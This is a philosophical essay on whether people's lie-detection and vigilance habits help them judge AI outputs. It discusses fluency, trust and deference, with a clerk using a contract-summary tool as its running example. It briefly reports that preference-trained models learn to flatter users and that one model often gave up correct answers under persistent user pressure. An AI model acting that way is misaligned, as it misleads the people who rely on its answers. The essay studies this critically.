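Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony* (2016), replied to Michaelian and Shieber that monitoring can be effective in one environment and not in another. In her example, quoted by Grodniewicz, Ella is a teenager whose friends value honesty more than tact. They rarely lie, and when they do, they are unpractised and embarrassed, so Ella notices. Then she moves to a school where many pupils lie often and well. She is as perceptive as before, but that is no longer good enough. For Fricker, an experiment shows how well people monitor in everyday life only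 if it resembles their everyday surroundings. Even a poor result would not show that people cannot learn to do better.

Graham, who thinks the research refutes the folk theory of lying, calls this objection reasonable. Grodniewicz finds it unreasonable because no experiment could meet the demand. Every pupil at Ella's school talks to different people, so each has her own environment, which changes as she makes new friends. The studies closest to what Fricker asks for are of couples, friends, and parents with their children. Many found that people were worse at catching lies from those close to them than from strangers, though more confident. Where people did better, they were still right no more than 65 per cent of the time. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) likewise notes that accuracy varies little between settings and barely between individuals.

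Fricker is right that a laboratory is an odd place to talk to people, and nobody has tested monitoring in a circle of friends like Ella's. But the example of Ella supports Fricker's view less than it seems to. Ella's friends at the old school hardly ever lie, so she would be wrong only slightly more often if she stopped monitoring them and believed everything they said. At the new school, lies are common enough to make monitoring worthwhile, but her monitoring doesn't work there.

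### Sensitivity and criterion

How much monitoring adds depends on its sensitivity, its criterion and the share of statements that are true. In signal detection theory, each statement gives the hearer an impression of how suspicious it is. False statements seem more suspicious on average, but some true statements seem more suspicious than some false ones. Sensitivity (*d*′) is the difference between the average suspicion for false statements and for true ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the hearer starts rejecting statements.

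The acceptance rates in Bond and DePaulo correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.2, where 0 means that the hearer cannot tell lies from truths. The impressions that lies and truths make on her therefore overlap almost completely. In the studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that results varied across studies mainly because judges were more suspicious in some than in others (a difference in criterion), and much less because they were more discerning (a difference in sensitivity).

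Let *t* be the share of statements that are true, *h* the share of true statements that the hearer accepts, and *f* the share of false statements that she accepts. Then the share of her accepted statements that are true is

*th* / (*th* + (1 − *t*)*f*).

Michaelian uses an equivalent formula. Iizuka's formula, from the first section, is the special case in which the filter is equally accurate with true and false statements.

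Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 statements a person hears are false, and that all 50 are lies. If she believes everything, 95 per cent of her new beliefs are true. If she judges as Bond and DePaulo's participants did, she accepts 61 per cent of the truths and 53 per cent of the lies, or about 580 true statements and 27 false ones. About 95.6 per cent of what she accepts is then true. To make this small gain, she rejects about 370 true statements along with 23 or 24 lies, so about 94 per cent of what she rejects is true.

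Other settings give the results below. The lenient hearers accept 95 per cent of true statements and the strict one accepts 20 per cent.

| Hearer | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Share of accepted statements that are true | True statements lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 950 | 50 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Judges at Bond and DePaulo's rates | 580 | 27 | 95.6% | 370 |
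| Lenient, *d*′ = 0.2 | 902 | 46 | 95.1% | 48 |
| Strict, *d*′ = 0.2 | 190 | 7 | 96.2% | 760 |
| Lenient, *d*′ = 2 | 902 | 18 | 98.0% | 48 |

With sensitivity this low, no criterion helps much. The strict hearer loses four-fifths of the truths to gain little more than one percentage point. A hearer with a *d*′ of 2 does much better while being no stricter than the lenient hearer with a *d*′ of 0.2. Michaelian also reports rates from a model by Park and Levine, in which hearers accept 78 per cent of truths and catch 35 per cent of lies. The gain is still small at those rates, with 95.8 per cent true beliefs and about 210 lost truths.

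### The redundancy challenge

The gain would still be small if lies were more common. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, monitoring multiplies the odds that an accepted statement is true by 61/53, or about 1.15, whatever those odds were before. If half of all statements were lies, monitoring would raise the share of accepted statements that are true only from 50 to about 53.5 per cent. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) accordingly argues that monitoring is on a par with blind trust. Monitoring gives reliable results only where speakers are honest enough that trusting everyone would too, and elsewhere both fail.

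Levine and colleagues had earlier recorded truths and lies from two students and made up sequences in which 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the statements were honest. Judges were more accurate when more of the statements were honest. But a judge who believed everything in the most honest sequence would have been right 75 per cent of the time without monitoring anyone, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that monitoring works in ordinary life, where most statements are honest.

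Herbert uses this to challenge reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who wants red marbles can draw blindfolded from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue ones and will mostly get red. Inspecting each marble would also work, but it isn't needed. Herbert argues that speakers are mostly honest because they feel guilty about lying and fear what others will do if they find out. A hearer who merely understands what people say and believes it will therefore form mostly true beliefs. A reliabilist who says that hearers must monitor in order to gain knowledge can't justify this by saying that their beliefs would otherwise be unreliable.

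Herbert grants for the sake of argument that monitoring makes a reliable process more reliable, but holds that monitoring can be preferable without being required. For example, Fatima asks Katya what she had for dinner three nights ago, and Katya correctly remembers that it was pasta. It would have been safer for Fatima to check the journal in which Katya records her meals, but Fatima surely knows the answer without it. Requiring the most reliable process available would have the strange result that, if shops began to sell spectacles more accurate than human eyes, people without them would no longer know what they saw.

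Herbert's conclusion is about knowledge, but a practical decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the hearer gives up about 16 truths for every lie she avoids, so monitoring is worthwhile only if believing a lie is more than 16 times as harmful as missing a truth. It might be when a very large contract is at stake. She could also check the statements that seem suspicious to her instead of discarding them. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, about one in 17 of the statements she checked would be false, compared with one in 20 if she picked statements at random.

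Knowing something about the source can help catch far more errors. Suppose the purchasing office's tool produces 1,000 summaries, 50 of them wrong, and 40 of the errors are in the 100 summaries of contracts with handwritten amendments. The rule-following clerk opens those 100 contracts and enters the other 900 summaries unread. Almost 99 per cent of the summaries she enters unread are then correct, and she finds an error in two of every five she checks. Michaelian would call her monitoring knowledge-based rather than cue-based. He thinks such monitoring catches few liars, because hearers often know little about a speaker and because someone's past honesty is a poor guide to whether she is lying now. The clerk's task is easier if the errors are concentrated in contracts that share a visible feature.

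### Why speakers are mostly honest

So far, the calculation has taken the number of lies as given. Grodniewicz thinks monitoring is a large part of why there are so few. People occasionally catch a liar, more often afterwards than on the spot, and liars who are caught lose others' trust. This risk makes people lie less, so everyone hears fewer falsehoods. In his terms, filtering is effective in the long term but not in real time.

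The idea comes from a dispute about *Epistemic Vigilance*. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, denied that vigilance does much to keep communication reliable. Dan Sperber, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. The two views are closer than they sound, because Michaelian also explains honesty by what deters people from lying. Two of these deterrents, guilt and the effort of keeping a story straight, don't require a vigilant hearer, but the third, punishment, depends on somebody catching the liar.

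Grodniewicz admits that the long-term claim is harder to test than people's failure to detect lies as they are told. His best evidence is an analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues of 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, each participant rolled a die and received more money for reporting a higher number. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. The wish to seem honest fits Grodniewicz's account, but the experiments do not show how much of that wish comes from other people's vigilance. The wish to be honest may come from upbringing. Levine puts more weight on the cultures and religions that try to prevent lying.

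If the long-term claim is right, Herbert's calculation shows only that one person can stop monitoring without much loss while others continue. If everyone stopped, speakers would have less to fear, and the share of true statements might fall below 95 per cent. But this does not support requiring each hearer to monitor. Grodniewicz concludes instead that hearers have a presumptive right to believe what people tell them because they belong to a community that keeps speakers honest. Small children have this right even if they cannot filter anything. The credulous clerk would have it too, when he talks to people. His acceptance would be reasonable because of what others do, but he would still not be assessing anything. The argument depends on speakers having reputations to lose, so it cannot simply be applied to machines.

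Researchers also disagree about whether hearers monitor all the time. According to Levine, people assume that a speaker is honest until something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive for lying, an incoherent story or a warning from someone else. Grodniewicz argues that some low-level monitoring must always be running, or hearers would not notice the triggers. Michaelian thinks that constant monitoring for lies would take more effort than it is worth, because the signs are so weak. He thinks hearers start monitoring a transparent liar only after she behaves oddly enough to attract their attention, and that this monitoring is conscious. The validation experiments support the view that people constantly check content, but they do not settle whether people also constantly check speakers for signs of lying.

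### What else could make monitoring necessary

Some reliabilists say that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person got it right through an ability of her own, and monitoring might be that ability. Herbert replies that understanding a language is also an ability, and a fallible one, as anyone learning a new language knows. If a hearer understands a true statement and believes it, she has got something right through that ability, even if she did not monitor the speaker.

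Herbert leaves open two other ways to defend monitoring. The first is to say that a hearer's beliefs must be rational as well as reliably formed, and that being rational includes keeping them coherent. Goldberg's Polyanna, who would believe anything anyone told her, would then fail the rationality requirement even if everyone around her were honest. The second is to say that accepting things without monitoring is an intellectual vice, because it shows too little concern for the truth. Herbert thinks this second defense must still explain what the virtuous way of accepting testimony is, and why it excludes acceptance without monitoring.

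The appeal to coherence fits the evidence better. It requires only weak monitoring, which the validation experiments suggest hearers do automatically. Hearers do not have to read faces or voices, which people do poorly. Believing that Wednesday's absurd fee is real would conflict with what the credulous clerk knows about business, however accurate the tool usually was.

Still, if the check runs in nearly everyone and nobody can switch it off, having it is no achievement. Herbert himself suggests that monitoring may fail to operate only in unusual cases, such as in people with brain damage. The credulous clerk probably has the same check as the alert clerk, and may even slow down briefly at the absurd fee. A requirement that distinguishes the two has to concern what they do next, when the alert clerk opens the contract and the credulous clerk enters the summary.

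## Whether monitoring learned on people works on AI systems

Lie-detection experiments test whether people notice that a speaker is insincere. Listeners also try to judge whether a speaker knows the subject, using signs such as fluency, confidence, technical vocabulary and whether she has anything to gain by persuading them. Language models produce most of these signs in nearly everything they write. A clerk who learned to look for these signs in people may therefore keep checking for them in the tool's summaries but find out very little by doing so.

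### Signs that cost a speaker something

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus explains why writing style is normally useful evidence of expertise. Someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, and the same generally holds in other fields, though glib people are an exception. A language model learns to produce text that resembles existing text, so it can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is right.

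A reader who judges a model's answers by their fluency, as she would a person's, can trust them too much. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people answer fluently 80 per cent of the time when they are right and 40 per cent of the time when they are wrong. Fluency then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If a model answers fluently 99 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, its fluency doesn't change the odds. If that model is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that a fluent answer is right are still 4 to 1, but a reader who applies the rule she learned from people will put them at 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. Fluency may still help her tell a good model from a crude one, but it won't help her tell which of the good model's answers are right.

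A chatbot's lack of self-interest is also misleading. People are wary of what a salesman tells them because he earns a commission. A chatbot earns none, so people don't have this cue to be wary, but the organisation that deploys it may well have interests. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that distrust is justified when the social context gives a person good reason to think that someone is using a system against her interests. If a supplier had provided the purchasing office's tool, the clerks would have such a reason, though they could not find it in the wording of any summary.

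Labelling AI-generated text may not solve the problem. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which such labels made people rate news headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The labels seem to have made readers more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Honest non-signals

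In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) calls features such as a model's fluency, helpfulness and lack of personal motive "honest non-signals". The model really has these features, but they don't indicate what they would in a person, who has to spend effort or take risks to display them. Maynard hypothesizes that they lower people's epistemic vigilance even when nobody intends to deceive anyone.

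People already ignore many signals that take little effort to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that his product is the best. Maynard thinks this defence is unlikely to work on a model, because its prose looks as though it took effort, it has no visible motive to arouse suspicion, and its answer fits the user's question, which would be a sign of real attention in a person.

He proposes four mechanisms:

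- Readers treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, and a model's prose is easy to read whether or not it is accurate.
- The combination of warmth and apparent competence would mark a person as a trustworthy expert, but the model has nothing at stake and may not show where its competence ends.
- Users delegate the evaluation itself, for instance by asking the model whether an argument is good.
- Developers train models on people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so the model learns to flatter.

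A user can delegate judgment to the tool without misreading any sign. A clerk might ask the tool whether the summary it wrote is accurate and enter the summary if the answer is yes. But that answer is another output that somebody has to accept or reject. Kubsch makes the same point about asking a second model to judge the first, and concludes that delegating the final judgment is self-defeating.

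Maynard acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis directly. The strongest evidence is for the fluency mechanism. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that fluency affected people's judgments of truth even when they had knowledge that contradicted the statement, and a later study found that the effect persisted despite explicit warnings. Maynard also cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, in which AI-generated messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. But the AI messages may simply have contained better arguments, so the participants' vigilance could have been working normally. Maynard suggests testing whether people find AI text more credible than equally fluent human text. The test should include both true and false statements, to show whether people are worse at telling them apart when reading AI text or more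 willing to accept both.

The hypothesis also needs sharper predictions about experts. Maynard expects weaker effects when users know the subject well, receive warnings, compare sources or repeatedly see the system fail. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. An expert might catch technical errors and still accept the model's framing of the problem. But unless researchers specify in advance when they expect each effect, almost any result about experts would fit the hypothesis.

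Vigilance is partly learned, and Maynard notes that people became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. They can learn something similar about AI only if its errors have recognisable signs. If wrong answers are worded the same way as right ones, experience can make a clerk more suspicious of all summaries but no better at picking out the bad ones. The rule-following clerk avoided this problem because the sign she found, the handwritten amendment, was in the contract, not the summary.

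### How confident prose overrides a warning

A reader can also fail to scrutinize a claim after her automatic check has raised a doubt about its content. Kubsch tries to explain this by distinguishing the check from the disposition to heed it and from calibration. The check compares a claim only with the beliefs it brings to mind, and it produces a degree of apparent trustworthiness rather than a verdict of true or false. Closer scrutiny takes effort, so it begins only when a claim seems doubtful enough, and calibration sets that threshold. If the disposition to heed the check is weak, an impressive style can make the claim seem trustworthy enough that she doesn't scrutinize it.

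Kubsch's example is a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI correctly answers that some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor, she accepts the answer because it fits what she knows. If the AI answers that each bounce simply uses up some energy, she rejects it because she knows that energy is conserved and the answer leaves out where the energy went.

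A third possible answer sounds expert but is wrong. It uses the work-energy theorem to attribute the ball's lost energy to gravity, which does negative work on the ball as it rises. The student can sense that this does not quite fit. If she thought further, she would realise that the ball regains on the way down all the energy it lost to gravity on the way up, so the missing energy must be lost at the floor. But the terminology impresses her, and she does not pursue her doubt. She already has the knowledge she needs, so teaching her more physics would not necessarily help.

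The same thing could happen with Wednesday's absurd cancellation fee. Suppose the summary describes the fee as "reflecting cumulative early-termination exposure". The credulous clerk hesitates, doesn't recognise the phrase, assumes the tool has accounted for something he overlooked, and enters the fee.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for the crucial step is indirect. The validation experiments show that readers slow down at a contradiction, but not what they do about it. Fazio's participants may have overridden a doubt, or they may never have applied their knowledge. Kubsch proposes a test in which students do science with an AI partner and researchers plant errors in its output. Each error contradicts something the student has been shown to know, and nobody asks the students to look for errors. Kubsch would count a missed error as a failure of disposition, but it could also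 mean that the automatic check never brought the relevant belief to mind. Recording reading times would help distinguish the two, because a student who slows down at the error and then accepts it has probably overridden a warning.

Readers can learn to be suspicious of confidence that never varies. But a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues, which Kubsch cites, found that people keep preferring the more confident source until something, such as an error, shows that its confidence was unwarranted. A user who never catches the model making an error would have no such reason to change her mind.

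### Where the reader's knowledge runs out

Checking content against one's own knowledge requires no information about the source, so it works as well on a model's output as on a person's. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, it answered that the name referred to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who has never heard of the thesis can still see the mistake, because Popper and Lewis don't match the names Rudner and Douglas.

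Magnus thinks that plausibility is useful only for rejecting a chatbot's claims. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little is at stake, we may have enough reason to believe her, partly because she would normally say if she were guessing. The chatbots Magnus discusses don't indicate when they are guessing. If developers can train models to hedge when they are likely to be wrong, Magnus's objection will weaken.

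The content check is weakest on subjects people know little about, which is where they most want help. Misconceptions lead readers to misjudge claims, and a reader with no relevant beliefs has nothing that could contradict a claim. Kubsch argues that readers who can't relate a claim to anything they know should treat that as a warning, and either leave the question open or consult a textbook or a person who can judge.

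Readers who cannot evaluate the content usually turn to the source and ask who is speaking and how that person would know. In plain chat there is no such person. Kubsch thinks readers then imagine one, based on the answer's register and confidence and on their own idea of how an expert sounds. If he is right, habits learned on people do the most harm here, because readers believe they have assessed the source when they have only assessed the style again.

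Another method is to ask the source about things one already knows. Magnus observes that it would be a coincidence if a human expert's reliability ended exactly where one's own knowledge did. But throughout 2023, ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument about inductive risk well and then get an obscure related thesis badly wrong. Newer models may get this example right, but a user still needs some reason to think that accuracy on one topic carries over to another. The rule-following clerk has to assume less, because she tested the tool on the same kind of document that she now accepts unread. Magnus's warning that developers keep changing their systems matters more for her, because she tested last year's version.

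### What replaces a speaker's reputation

Grodniewicz and Sperber think that people are honest partly because liars risk losing others' trust. The psychologist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance* with Sperber, has argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch accepts this for human communication, where a confident speaker damages her reputation if she turns out to be wrong. A model has no reputation to lose and feels no guilt, so Kubsch thinks Mercier's optimism does not extend to AI.

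The company behind the model does have a reputation, however. Users who notice errors may complain, rate answers badly or switch to a competitor, and the company can then retrain the model. Users' vigilance therefore still affects what the model tells people, but only through errors that someone notices. Training on users' reactions would tend to remove absurd fees sooner than plausible fees copied from the wrong contract, and it could reward flattery. Magnus adds that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, outsiders cannot tell whether it has improved generally or the company has fixed only that answer.

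Systematic testing is a better substitute, because testers who know the right answers can count errors that ordinary users would miss. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature. The check found that 44.5 per cent of the references did not exist. A reader could not have estimated this from the prose, since an invented reference looks just like a real one. But a test supports a clerk's reliance only if it resembles her task and she learns the results.

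### Reliable but unsafe

Suppose testing showed that the tool was right 99 per cent of the time. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that the clerks still could not gain knowledge simply by trusting it. He grants that generative AI is generally reliable, meaning it is very likely to be right. But he thinks knowledge also requires safety, meaning the belief could not easily have been false.

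His examples are meant to separate the two. A parachute with a design flaw might open 99 per cent of the time but still come close to failing on every jump. Someone who believes his lottery ticket has lost, merely because the odds are long, is almost certainly right. But he doesn't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. He would know it if he read the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

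Pritchard thinks AI outputs are like the belief about the lottery ticket. Models usually give true answers because their training has made them good at imitating experts, but they also invent facts and sources in surprising places. He borrows the term "epistemic indifference" for their lack of concern for whether an answer is true. A true answer could therefore easily have been false, and someone who believes it only because the AI gave it does not know it. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they have independent support, for example from checking the output for errors.

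Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Stephen Hetherington, for instance, has argued that knowledge can include luck. Even if knowledge does require safety, it is less clear that reasonable reliance does. Two parachutes might each fail once in a hundred jumps, although one nearly fails every time and the other opens firmly unless it has a hidden defect. A parachutist who knew only this would have no reason to prefer either, and would refuse both because a one per cent chance of death is too high. Similarly, a clerk may reasonably accept a one per cent error rate for small contracts, even if Pritchard is right that she doesn't know any particular summary to be correct.

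Pritchard's evidence for indifference is also open to question. He says that models usually retract a false answer as soon as a user challenges it, which neither a confused expert nor a determined liar would do. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often recent models give in to pressure from users. Under what it labels plain or identity pressure, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded in 39.5 per cent of cases when the user was right and in 2.8 per cent when the user was wrong. With persistent users, the figures were 82.8 and 21.3 per cent. The model often failed to retract a wrong answer at first, and its concessions depended heavily on whether the user was right. This does not look like indifference, though it does not show that the model has any concern for truth. The 21.3 per cent figure gives Pritchard some support of another kind, because persistent users could often talk the model out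 of a correct answer.

It is also difficult to decide how broadly to describe the basis of a belief. A respected newspaper may be a safe source for lottery results but a hopeless one for horoscopes, and Pritchard considers only the lottery results. By the same standard, one should assess a particular model on a particular kind of question. If a model names the capital of France correctly however one words the question, that answer could not easily have been false, even if the model gives false answers about obscure court cases. Pritchard's argument then applies only to some uses of AI. The user still has to know which ones, and Pritchard could reply that someone who simply trusts AI does not make that distinction.

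Pritchard does not discuss systems that search for sources and cite them, and they complicate his premises. If a chatbot links to the newspaper's lottery page and the user reads that page, her belief rests on the newspaper and is as safe as before. If she reads only the chatbot's answer, her belief also depends on whether the system found the right page and reported it correctly. Searching reduces the need to invent facts, but the system can still fail at either step. Similarly, the purchasing office's tool works from the contract but can still misread it. Whether its true summaries are safe depends on how small a change in the document or the instructions would have produced a false one. Testers could investigate this by making such changes.

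A good track record does not by itself answer Pritchard's objection. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron's view that people can appropriately trust AI systems nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. This answers the objection that such systems are opaque. But the lottery player also has an excellent inductive basis for believing the ticket will lose, so Pritchard could accept all of Robertson's claims about reliability and still deny that the user has knowledge.

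### How much weight an output should have

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) proposes a total-evidence view, on which a user treats an AI system's output as a weighty reason and adds it to her own. He argues against AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons. The main argument for preemptionism is that when a system is more accurate than its user, mixing in her opinion will lower accuracy. Lange objects that no system has considered everything, that users may come to think the system infallible, and that they would lose the basis for noticing its mistakes.

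A simple calculation shows that this need not lower accuracy. Suppose the tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time, a clerk does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the tool is right is

0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80),

or about 83 per cent. The clerk should follow the tool, just as preemptionism recommends. But suppose that she has noticed a glaring inconsistency, of a kind on which she is right 99 per cent of the time. The probability that the tool is right then falls to about 16 per cent. Considering all the evidence is harmful only if she gives her own opinion too much weight, which people who don't know their own accuracy may well do.

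Lange states his view as a rule under which the user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons that the system has plausibly not taken into account. The rule-following clerk's policy on handwritten amendments covers the first situation, and the alert clerk's sense that a fee is absurd may cover the last. Neither clerk has any regular way of discovering the other two.

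When none of the four situations applies, Lange's user defers, so in ordinary cases his rule looks much like preemptionism with exceptions. The rule also applies only to systems that have earned the status of an authority. Lange thinks few current systems qualify, because a system must show sustained accuracy, allow continuing checks and give users a way to notice when something is wrong. He says narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close.

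*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") comes closer to defending the alert clerk. It adopts the view that trusting something can mean no longer questioning whether it is doing its job, and accepts that people can trust AI systems in this sense. But it argues that they should never do so blindly, and that vigilance should accompany their trust. It defines vigilance as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, at least temporarily, when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. Vigilance in this sense does not include actively searching for such signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust.

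Magnus disagrees, arguing that people should believe a chatbot only on the basis of reflection and should not adopt an unquestioning attitude towards it. The disagreement matters most when an error leaves no sign the user could recognise. A clerk with the disposition *Caveat Usor* recommends would stop at the absurd fee but enter the plausible fee from the wrong contract. To catch that error, somebody has to open contracts that give no cause for suspicion.

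## Habitual use that stays responsive to failure

A clerk who has entered thousands of summaries no longer thinks about the tool when she enters another. The best argument for calling this responsible is that she resembles a skilled worker, who doesn't think about her equipment while it works but notices when it fails. On this view, habit is compatible with vigilance as long as it stops when something goes wrong.

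### Habit and skill

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguishes blind habits from intelligent capacities. An adult walking along a pavement acts from blind habit, without care, vigilance or criticism. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing, stays ready for emergencies and tends not to repeat a mistake. Each performance of a blind habit copies the one before, whereas the exercise of an intelligent capacity is modified by earlier performances. People acquire habits by drill, as recruits learn to slope arms, and intelligent capacities by training, which develops the learner's own judgment through criticism and example.

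Ryle argues against the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule and then applies it. A person can also consider a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required considering a further rule, nobody could ever begin. So the intelligence must lie in how a person does something, not in a separate act of thought beforehand. A boy who has played chess for a while keeps to the rules without thinking of them, and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden move. He may even have become unable to state the rules while still knowing how to play.

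Like this boy, the alert clerk responds to irregularities without consulting a rule. But the comparison is imperfect, because Ryle expects people who exercise an intelligent capacity to mind what they are doing. Tsai (2022), in *Habit*, uses Ryle's remarks to define a habit as an acquired disposition whose exercise is repeated, automatic and uniform, and a skill as one whose exercise is modified, mindful and multiform. The credulous clerk's acceptance is a habit by this definition. The alert clerk falls between habit and skill, because she gives the summaries little attention but doesn't treat them all alike.

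Nathan Brett, whose objection Tsai discusses, thinks that people commonly combine habit with responsiveness. People walking on ordinary pavements step around kerbs and other pedestrians, often without deciding to, and a dentist can make a habit of washing his hands attentively. Tsai distinguishes starting an activity out of habit from carrying it out habitually. Someone might turn to a chatbot out of habit every morning and then read its answers carefully, so evidence that people use AI habitually does not show that they accept its outputs habitually.

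One performance rarely shows which kind of disposition a person has. Ryle says that when a soldier hits a bull's-eye, we learn whether it was luck by seeing how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves. A camera cannot record the skill separately from the shot, because a skill is a disposition, not an event. For the same reason, the supervisor in the purchasing office could not use a recording of the error-free Tuesday to tell the clerks apart.

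### Tools that drop out of attention

Philosophers call a tool phenomenally transparent when a skilled user attends to the task and not to the tool. Martin Heidegger's example is a carpenter who attends to her work rather than her hammer, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty's is a blind person who is aware of the things her cane touches but not of the cane. A system is also called transparent when people understand how it works, but a language model can be phenomenally transparent without being transparent in that sense. The summary tool is phenomenally transparent to a clerk if she thinks "the notice period is 30 days" and not "the tool gives the notice period as 30 days".

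Designers often aim for this kind of transparency. Wheeler argues in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* that it can be dangerous in AI, because neural networks sometimes classify things in ways no person would. In one experiment, a network trained to recognise cars stopped recognising them after researchers changed the images too slightly for people to see. A user focused on her task rather than the system may act on such a classification without noticing that it differs from her own judgment.

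Wheeler's example is the iCart, a supermarket trolley with a display in its handle that shows which of three health categories a product belongs to. He imagines a later version that learns its categories from data and shows them as simple colours. A shopper who responds to the colours fluently might go home with unhealthy snacks that she believes are good for her. This would do little harm, but the same could happen with a medical or financial system. Wheeler at first recommended that designers resist making such systems transparent. He later proposed a "sweet spot" in which a device enters the user's awareness, as a road sign does, without interrupting what she is doing.

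Part of the debate is whether devices can literally become parts of a person's mind. If they can, an AI system's errors might become the user's own errors. In an earlier argument, Wheeler assumed that a device has to be transparent to become part of the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny this in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. The practical worry doesn't depend on who is right, because a clerk who misses a wrong notice period will enter it whether or not the tool is part of her mind.

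### Amna and Saira

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, reply to Wheeler by imagining EarSpeak, a device that names the objects in front of its wearer through an earpiece. In their example, Amna buys an early version that stays silent about closed doors. Because she never knows whether silence means the way is clear, she has to attend constantly to the device and her surroundings, and she decides to return it. Naeem and Hauser conclude that many unreliable tools will never become transparent, because people either watch them closely or stop using them.

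This conclusion depends on how soon people find out about errors. Amna finds out as soon as she walks into a door. A clerk who enters the wrong notice period may find out two years later, when the firm tries to cancel the contract, or not at all. An unreliable tool may become transparent if its errors have no immediate consequences for the user.

In a second version of the story, Amna cannot return the device. She decides to believe EarSpeak when it names an object and to conclude nothing when it is silent. At first this takes effort, but eventually she ignores the silences without thinking, and the device becomes transparent to her. Naeem and Hauser use this case to distinguish the reliability of a technology from the reliability of a person's way of using it.

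Relying on EarSpeak's silences as well as its announcements can lead to many more errors than relying on the announcements alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 1,000 situations EarSpeak names an object 400 times and is right 396 times. It is silent the other 600 times, and the way is clear in 450 of these. Someone who relied on both the announcements and the silences would be right 846 times, or about 85 per cent of the time. Amna relies only on the announcements, so she would be right 99 per cent of the times she relied on EarSpeak, but she would need her cane for the other 600 situations. Likewise, a clerk could believe what a summary states without assuming that the contract has no penalty clause just because the summary doesn't mention one.

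Amna can do this because EarSpeak's errors follow a pattern she can recognise. Saira, who is blind, has a harder problem. She has used a reliable EarSpeak for so long that she no longer notices it speaking, and would say only that she is aware of a door ahead. Then the device develops a new fault, such as missing one table in every hundred or calling tables desks.

Naeem and Hauser describe two ways Saira could discover the fault in EarSpeak. She is a computer engineer, so when she keeps bumping into tables, she can study the device's code and data. Using a tool fluently does not stop a person from examining it at another time, or even while using it. The second way requires no investigation. Saira is standing in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, but EarSpeak is silent. Because of this conflict, she becomes aware of the device as something that may be broken. Naeem and Hauser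 compare this to glimpsing a lion on a dark city street. The person dismisses the lion and realises that their eyes are unreliable in such poor light.

Saira needs EarSpeak least in her own kitchen, but she can test it there because she knows where the table is. If the device misses that table, it is probably missing things in unfamiliar rooms too, where she would have no reason to question its silence until she walked into something. A clerk can test the summary tool in the same way when it summarises a contract she happens to remember.

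How well this protects a user depends on how many of the errors she would recognise. Let *q* be the probability that she recognises any given error, independently of the others. On average she will accept

(1 − *q*)/*q*

errors before she recognises one. If she recognises one error in five, she accepts four on average before the first that she catches. If she recognises one in 50, she accepts 49. The tool's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. When errors are rarer, she takes longer to discover the problem but accepts the same number in the meantime. What matters most is how plausible the errors are to her, although a single one could be too many if it concerned a very large contract.

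### Cognitive integration

Naeem and Hauser's general condition comes from virtue reliabilism, the view that knowledge is, roughly, true belief reached through a person's own reliable ability. Virtue reliabilists have to explain when a new way of forming beliefs, such as using an instrument, becomes one of the person's own abilities. John Greco's answer is cognitive integration, which he calls a "function of cooperation and interaction" (quoted in Naeem and Hauser). The new process must work with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, so that its results can support or conflict with theirs.

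Naeem and Hauser describe a process as integrated if it is reliable and the person is in a position to become aware when it stops being reliable. Palermos argues in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* (2014) that integration provides a minimal but adequate standard of subjective justification. Palermos also holds that a person's integrated abilities can extend to the artifacts she uses and to other people she works with.

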